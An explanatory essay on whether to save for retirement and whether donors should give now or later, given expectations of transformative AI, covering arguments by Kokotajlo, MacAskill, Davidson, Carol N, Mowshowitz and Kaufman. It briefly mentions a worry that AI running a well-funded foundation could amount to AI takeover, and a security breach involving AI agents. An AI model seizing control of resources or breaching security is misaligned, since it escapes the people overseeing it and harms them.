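Some people reply that a saver should plan only for the futures in which savings matter, because the futures in which money is worthless can't affect the decision. This is right about how to invest. Someone choosing between shares and bonds, for example, can ignore the futures in which both are worthless.

It is wrong about how much to save, because spending the money now has value whatever happens later. If savings have a 10% chance of mattering, a dollar is worth saving only if it would do more than ten times as much good in those futures as it would today. Kokotajlo made the same point, that savers should discount their savings by the probability that the money will be useless.

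A simple retirement rule that follows this logic is to multiply your usual savings by your estimate of the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before you retire. Someone who puts that chance at 50% would save half as much as usual.

The rule probably recommends saving too little. For example, someone might work for 40 years and then live for 20 years on savings, with no interest and no pension. If there is a 50% chance that AI makes those savings irrelevant by the time they retire, the best plan under logarithmic utility is to save 60% of the usual amount. With γ = 2, it is 78%. Saving only half would leave them poor in the future without transformative AI, where each missing dollar would hurt more. The calculation also leaves out the futures in which AI eliminates their wages and nobody supports them, which are a reason to save more.

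Rogelberg (2026) reports that Elon Musk became the world's first trillionaire when SpaceX went public in June 2026, after weeks of saying that money won't matter one day. According to VnExpress' *Elon Musk says saving for retirement will soon be 'irrelevant'*, Musk said his advice not to save for retirement applies "if any of the things that we've said are true", and he expects the transition to be "bumpy". Those things include an income that lets everyone have whatever they want (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). If the prediction is wrong or late, people who followed the advice will have too little saved.

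Many people have little protection against even a short disruption. In a Federal Reserve survey that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites, only 55% of American adults had enough emergency savings to cover three months of expenses. Fewer than half could pay a $2,000 bill from their savings.

Alexander is much more relaxed than most about life after the transition, but he too recommends savings for the transition itself. In *Open Thread 415*, he warns that people in the first industries to be automated may have a very bad time until the economy has grown enough to help them, and that their money may run out before then. These savings don't need a high return, but they must be available at short notice, so a pension that pays nothing until age 65 is little use to someone who loses their job to AI at 45.

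## Whether donors should give now or save for later

Someone who saves for personal use may eventually have enough, but a donor who wants to prevent malaria deaths or secure rights for future beings can still find a use for another billion dollars. Kokotajlo's point that half a planet would satisfy most people is therefore a weak argument against saving to give. Whether a donor should save depends on how much good a dollar would do for the cause now or later, and on how much other money would be funding the same work at the time.

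If savings grow tenfold and there is a 50% chance that the donor can use them, a saved dollar becomes five dollars on average. Waiting then beats giving now only if a later dollar does more than a fifth as much good as a present one. If savings grow a hundredfold, the threshold falls to a fiftieth. Donors face slightly different risks from people saving for themselves. Death matters less, because a foundation can outlive its founder, but donors may lose interest in the cause. If 10% lost interest each year, only 59% would still give as planned after five years, even if nobody took their money.

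A dollar given later can do less good if other people have already funded the best projects. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar does a tenth as much good in a cause that has ten times as much funding. And when people bid for influence, how much each one gets depends only on their share of the total bid.

### Billions now, trillions later

Kokotajlo argues against saving to give because donors will face more competition for influence after AGI. A donor who cares how people use the galaxies will then compete with everyone else who kept their wealth, perhaps $100 trillion in all. Today, only billions of dollars are going toward influencing how AGI turns out. A donor can lobby AI companies now to change their models' specifications or commit to particular values. If the total is $10 billion today and $100 trillion after AGI, a million dollars is one ten-thousandth of the money now and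 one hundred-millionth later. To make up the difference, the donor's savings would have to grow 10,000 times as much as everyone else's.

A commenter in the same discussion thought this too pessimistic, because most of the later money won't go towards shaping society. Less than 3% of income today goes to broadly altruistic purposes. The commenter put world wealth at $500 trillion, which makes $1 million two billionths of the total. Good investments might raise that share and the risk of confiscation might lower it, so it could end up about the same. But altruists could trade with the majority, who care mostly about what happens near them and might give up distant resources for little in return. Judged by the donor's own values, $1 million might therefore bring more than ten times as much influence as its share of wealth suggests, or at least 20 billionths of the total.

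The commenter then estimated how much the same $1 million could reduce existential risk if given now. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. If donors will spend about $10 billion on AI safety before the outcome is settled, and a further $10 billion would cut the risk by one percentage point, then $1 million cuts it by one in a million. If complete influence over the future is worth as much as humanity's survival, giving now is 50 times as good as saving. The commenter got 100 times by rounding the share of influence that the saved money would buy down from one in 50 million to one in 100 million.

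The result is less secure than a factor of 50 suggests, because several moderate changes can combine to reverse it. Each row of this table keeps the changes from the rows above.

| Assumption | Giving now, compared with saving |
|---|---|
| The commenter's figures | 50 times as good |
| An extra $10 billion cuts existential risk by 0.1 points | 5 times as good |
| Savings grow five times as much as world wealth | equally good |
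| A future fully shaped by the donor's values is worth ten times an average one | a tenth as good |

The effect of money on existential risk is the least certain of these inputs, since nobody has measured it. It also depends on how much others give. If donors spend $100 billion on AI safety instead of $10 billion, logarithmic returns alone would produce the figure in the second row. The commenter accepted that people with other reasonable inputs might prefer to save, and would have put at least some money into saving.

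### Earlier models of how fast to spend

Michael Dickens's *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a single fund that decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research. If the fund has paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, humanity survives and the remaining money does further good; otherwise, everyone dies. With a median AGI date around 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% of the fund a year. With a median ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year in the first decade, then 1–2% if AGI still hasn't arrived.

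These low rates depend partly on the assumption that leftover money is valuable. When Dickens gave it no value in an earlier draft, the recommended spending was much faster, and in some cases the recommendation was to spend everything at a certain point. In a more detailed model from 2022, a single funder likewise had only the goal of making AGI go well, and could buy both research and influence over AI developers. The recommended spending was 5% to 35% of capital a year, when donors were spending 3% at most.

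Both models treat all donors as a single donor. A reviewer of the 2022 model objected that a donor who controls only part of the money also has to consider how the others will respond, and the current dispute is largely about those other donors.

### The case for waiting

The philosopher Will MacAskill and the AI researcher Tom Davidson argue for waiting in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast episode from Forethought, the research group where both work. An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI doing AI research. MacAskill and Davidson want donors to spend most of their money during that period, which would come before the world Kokotajlo had in mind. Much could still be undecided then, and most of the hundred trillion dollars might not yet be competing with theirs.

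Some people think a donor who takes transformative AI seriously should expect savings to grow 10-fold to 100-fold, because markets don't seem to have priced in its effects. Bond yields give some evidence that markets don't expect explosive growth within a decade, but a donor can't tell from them which shares would rise a hundredfold.

Money should also be easier to use well. A charity that receives ten times its usual budget today can't do ten times as much, because it has to find, hire and train people. AI workers would remove that limit, as in Rudolf's argument. Donors could direct AI researchers to work that the market neglects, such as defences against engineered diseases, information security, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. They could also pay for progress in subjects that rely on reasoning rather than experiments, such as population ethics, which asks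 how to value the creation of new people.

If savings grow tenfold and research costs a tenth as much, a saved dollar buys a hundred times as much research. This does a hundred times as much good only if nobody else has already paid for the same work. MacAskill and Davidson expect many large institutions to be slow to notice how much prices have changed, which would leave what they call "crazy philanthropic bargains" to donors who adapt faster. Patents, for instance, reward inventors with a long monopoly, which makes little sense once invention is cheap. Donors could also use saved money to give ordinary people access to superintelligent medical and financial advice, which no donor can buy today and which might otherwise go to a small elite.

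MacAskill and Davidson themselves raise several doubts about waiting. New donors may crowd out old ones, sudden spending may attract grifters, and a richer world may have fewer problems that money can cheaply fix. Donors' values may also change while they wait. To guard against this, donors can irrevocably give the money to an independent foundation whose constitution fixes its purpose, though they then can't step in if the foundation makes bad choices. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor go further and suggest that wealthy donors hand over much of their giving to others.

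MacAskill's most serious worry is that large-scale giving may require funders to learn step by step, by making a grant, seeing what happens and adjusting. If each round takes a year, even a thousand AI researchers can't fit ten rounds into an intelligence explosion that lasts eighteen months.

Even MacAskill and Davidson consider the case for waiting much weaker for small donors. MacAskill estimates that good opportunities can currently absorb perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Someone with $10 billion would soon run out of them, but someone with $10,000 can give it all to one of the best and hardly reduce how much good the next dollar does there. Small donors can also do some things large ones can't. US law caps direct gifts to a candidate at $7,000 per donor for a primary and general election together, so campaigns need many donors. Groups that evaluate AI companies need money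 from people with no stake in those companies.

### Rival money and calendar time

MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might want to give away 5% of their budget before the end of 2029. Carol N (2026) puts the share at 30–50% in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, written for the charitable funding platform Manifund. For a donor with $10 billion, the higher estimate means giving $3–5 billion instead of $500 million.

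The main objection to waiting is that most of the future donors who believe in transformative AI already own AI shares, so their money will grow too. Carol N imagines a donor who can give $1 billion this year, which would be half of all the funding in the field. If they wait until their AI shares have grown tenfold, they will have $10 billion. But other people also hold AI shares that will become available for donations later. Those shares would provide $100 billion a year at today's prices and $1 trillion a year after the same growth, so the donor would then provide only about 1% of the funding.

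In this example, the tenfold growth cancels out because everyone's money grows. The donor loses influence because other people gain access to a large amount of money they can't yet spend. The argument for giving now is therefore strong only if that money becomes available and goes to the same causes. Carol N also assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of funding. This is roughly right for a political contest but wrong for vaccines, where the second billion still protects people after someone else has spent the first.

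A donor can make a single large bet on AI without being able to beat the market year after year. One reader of the post overlooked this when rejecting the promised returns altogether, suggesting that anyone who could reliably earn so much should start a competitor to the trading firm Jane Street. But a large bet can also fail, and an average return of tenfold may come from a small chance of an enormous gain. If a donor's giving has steeply diminishing returns, such a gamble is worth much less than a certain tenfold gain.

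Organisations also need time, which money can't replace, to find out what works and to earn the trust of governments and the public. An organisation that doubles its spending each year takes almost seven years to go from $5 million to $500 million. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes the nonprofit Redwood Research, which runs on a $36 million grant and investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's agents. Money given after the breach could not have created a respected investigator in time. A commenter on Carol N's post adds that some physical work has long lead times, such as growing crops under simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. AI may shorten the planning, but the crops would still take months to grow.

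MacAskill accepts part of this. Carol N quotes him as saying that it will often be best to spend money now on things that let donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. Carol N replies that ordinary giving does much the same, because it builds organisations and teaches donors what works. So they disagree mainly about how much useful spending of this kind is available. Carol N's examples don't settle that. Carol N expects $20 billion to be spent on the 2026 US elections and more in 2028, which shows that politics can absorb the money. But $1 billion would be only 5% of the 2026 total, and opponents might respond by spending more.

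Carol N also distrusts the plan to let AI run a foundation and solve alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend. Handing AI hundreds of billions of dollars sounds to Carol N like letting it take over. The danger depends on how well people can check the AI's work. A donor can confirm that a software flaw found by AI is real, but has no such test for its answer to what a good society looks like.

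The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls MacAskill's position "bonkers". By the time the savings have grown, Mowshowitz argues, either humanity will have lost or it will be winning and funding will be plentiful. In both cases the best chances to influence the outcome will have passed. This leaves out the case MacAskill cares about most, in which AI is already very useful and the outcome is still open. Nobody knows how long such a period would last. A prepared donor could do a great deal in three years, but two months might be too short even to finish selling shares.

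Mowshowitz also objects that investing in AI speeds up the problem the donor hopes to solve. The objection is strongest for someone who buys new shares from an AI company, which can spend the money on chips. Buying existing shares from another investor gives the company no money directly, though higher share prices make it easier for the company to raise money later.

### Giving before Anthropic's staff do

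Jeff Kaufman, who runs a project to detect new pandemics, made a simpler case for early giving in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025). Many Anthropic employees share the outlook of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, and Kaufman expected them to become rich soon and donate more. Suppose other people will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and a donor with $200,000 is deciding whether to give it all now or half each year. The second $100,000 would raise this year's funding by 9% but next year's by only 1%. If the same percentage rise does equal good in either year, that $100,000 would have to grow ninefold within a year to justify waiting.

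Some readers doubted that the money would come, and one gave a 50% chance that Anthropic would never go public. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, five times the figure Kaufman had used. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5% of its shares, which would be worth about $75 billion at that valuation, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future* (nescio13, 2026) reports that MacAskill told the Sunday Times the charitable money would arrive in stages over the next year. Donors who want to give before it arrives may have only months left.

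It is less certain how much of the money will reach any particular cause. Another reader of Kaufman's post observed that few people under 40 give away millions after a windfall, even if they had meant to. Donors may also spread their gifts over many years to save tax. Anthropic's staff will probably fund research into how AI models work, but they are unlikely to support a campaign to halt AI development. A donor who cares about the research therefore has good reason to give before Anthropic's staff do. That reason is weaker for a donor who supports the campaign, though the campaign may have other urgent needs.

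Savings held in AI shares could also lose most of their value before they are donated. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted reported an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that the largest existing funders of AI safety are also heavily exposed to AI. If so, a donor with cash would have few rivals after a crash, while a donor with AI shares would have lost money too. This is a reason to keep some charitable savings outside AI, though AI safety funding might also be less urgent after a crash if AI progress slowed.

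### Survival or a better future

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what donors most want to change. In a comment on the Manifund reply, Carol N attributes the disagreement between MacAskill and Mowshowitz to MacAskill's belief that some futures in which humanity survives are far better than others. If he is right, steering towards the best of those futures could be worth more than preventing extinction.

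Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the average surviving future is 10% as good as the best possible one. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% adds 0.1% of the best future's value. Raising the average quality from 10% to 11% adds 0.8%, eight times as much. If the average surviving future were already 90% as good as the best, an extra percentage point of survival would add 0.9%, slightly more than an extra point of quality. These figures compare equal improvements, but a dollar might improve one far more than the other.

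Whether to give now or later depends on when the important decisions will be made and whether money could still influence them then. Giving now can make sense even for a donor who cares most about the quality of the future, because developers are already choosing what values to train into their models. Kokotajlo's advice to lobby AI companies about those values is meant to improve the future as well as save it, and it only works while the companies are still deciding. Decisions about how to divide resources in space may come much later, when a donor could have far more money and far better advice. Waiting can also make sense for a donor who cares most about survival, because AI labour might do most of the useful safety research during the intelligence explosion.
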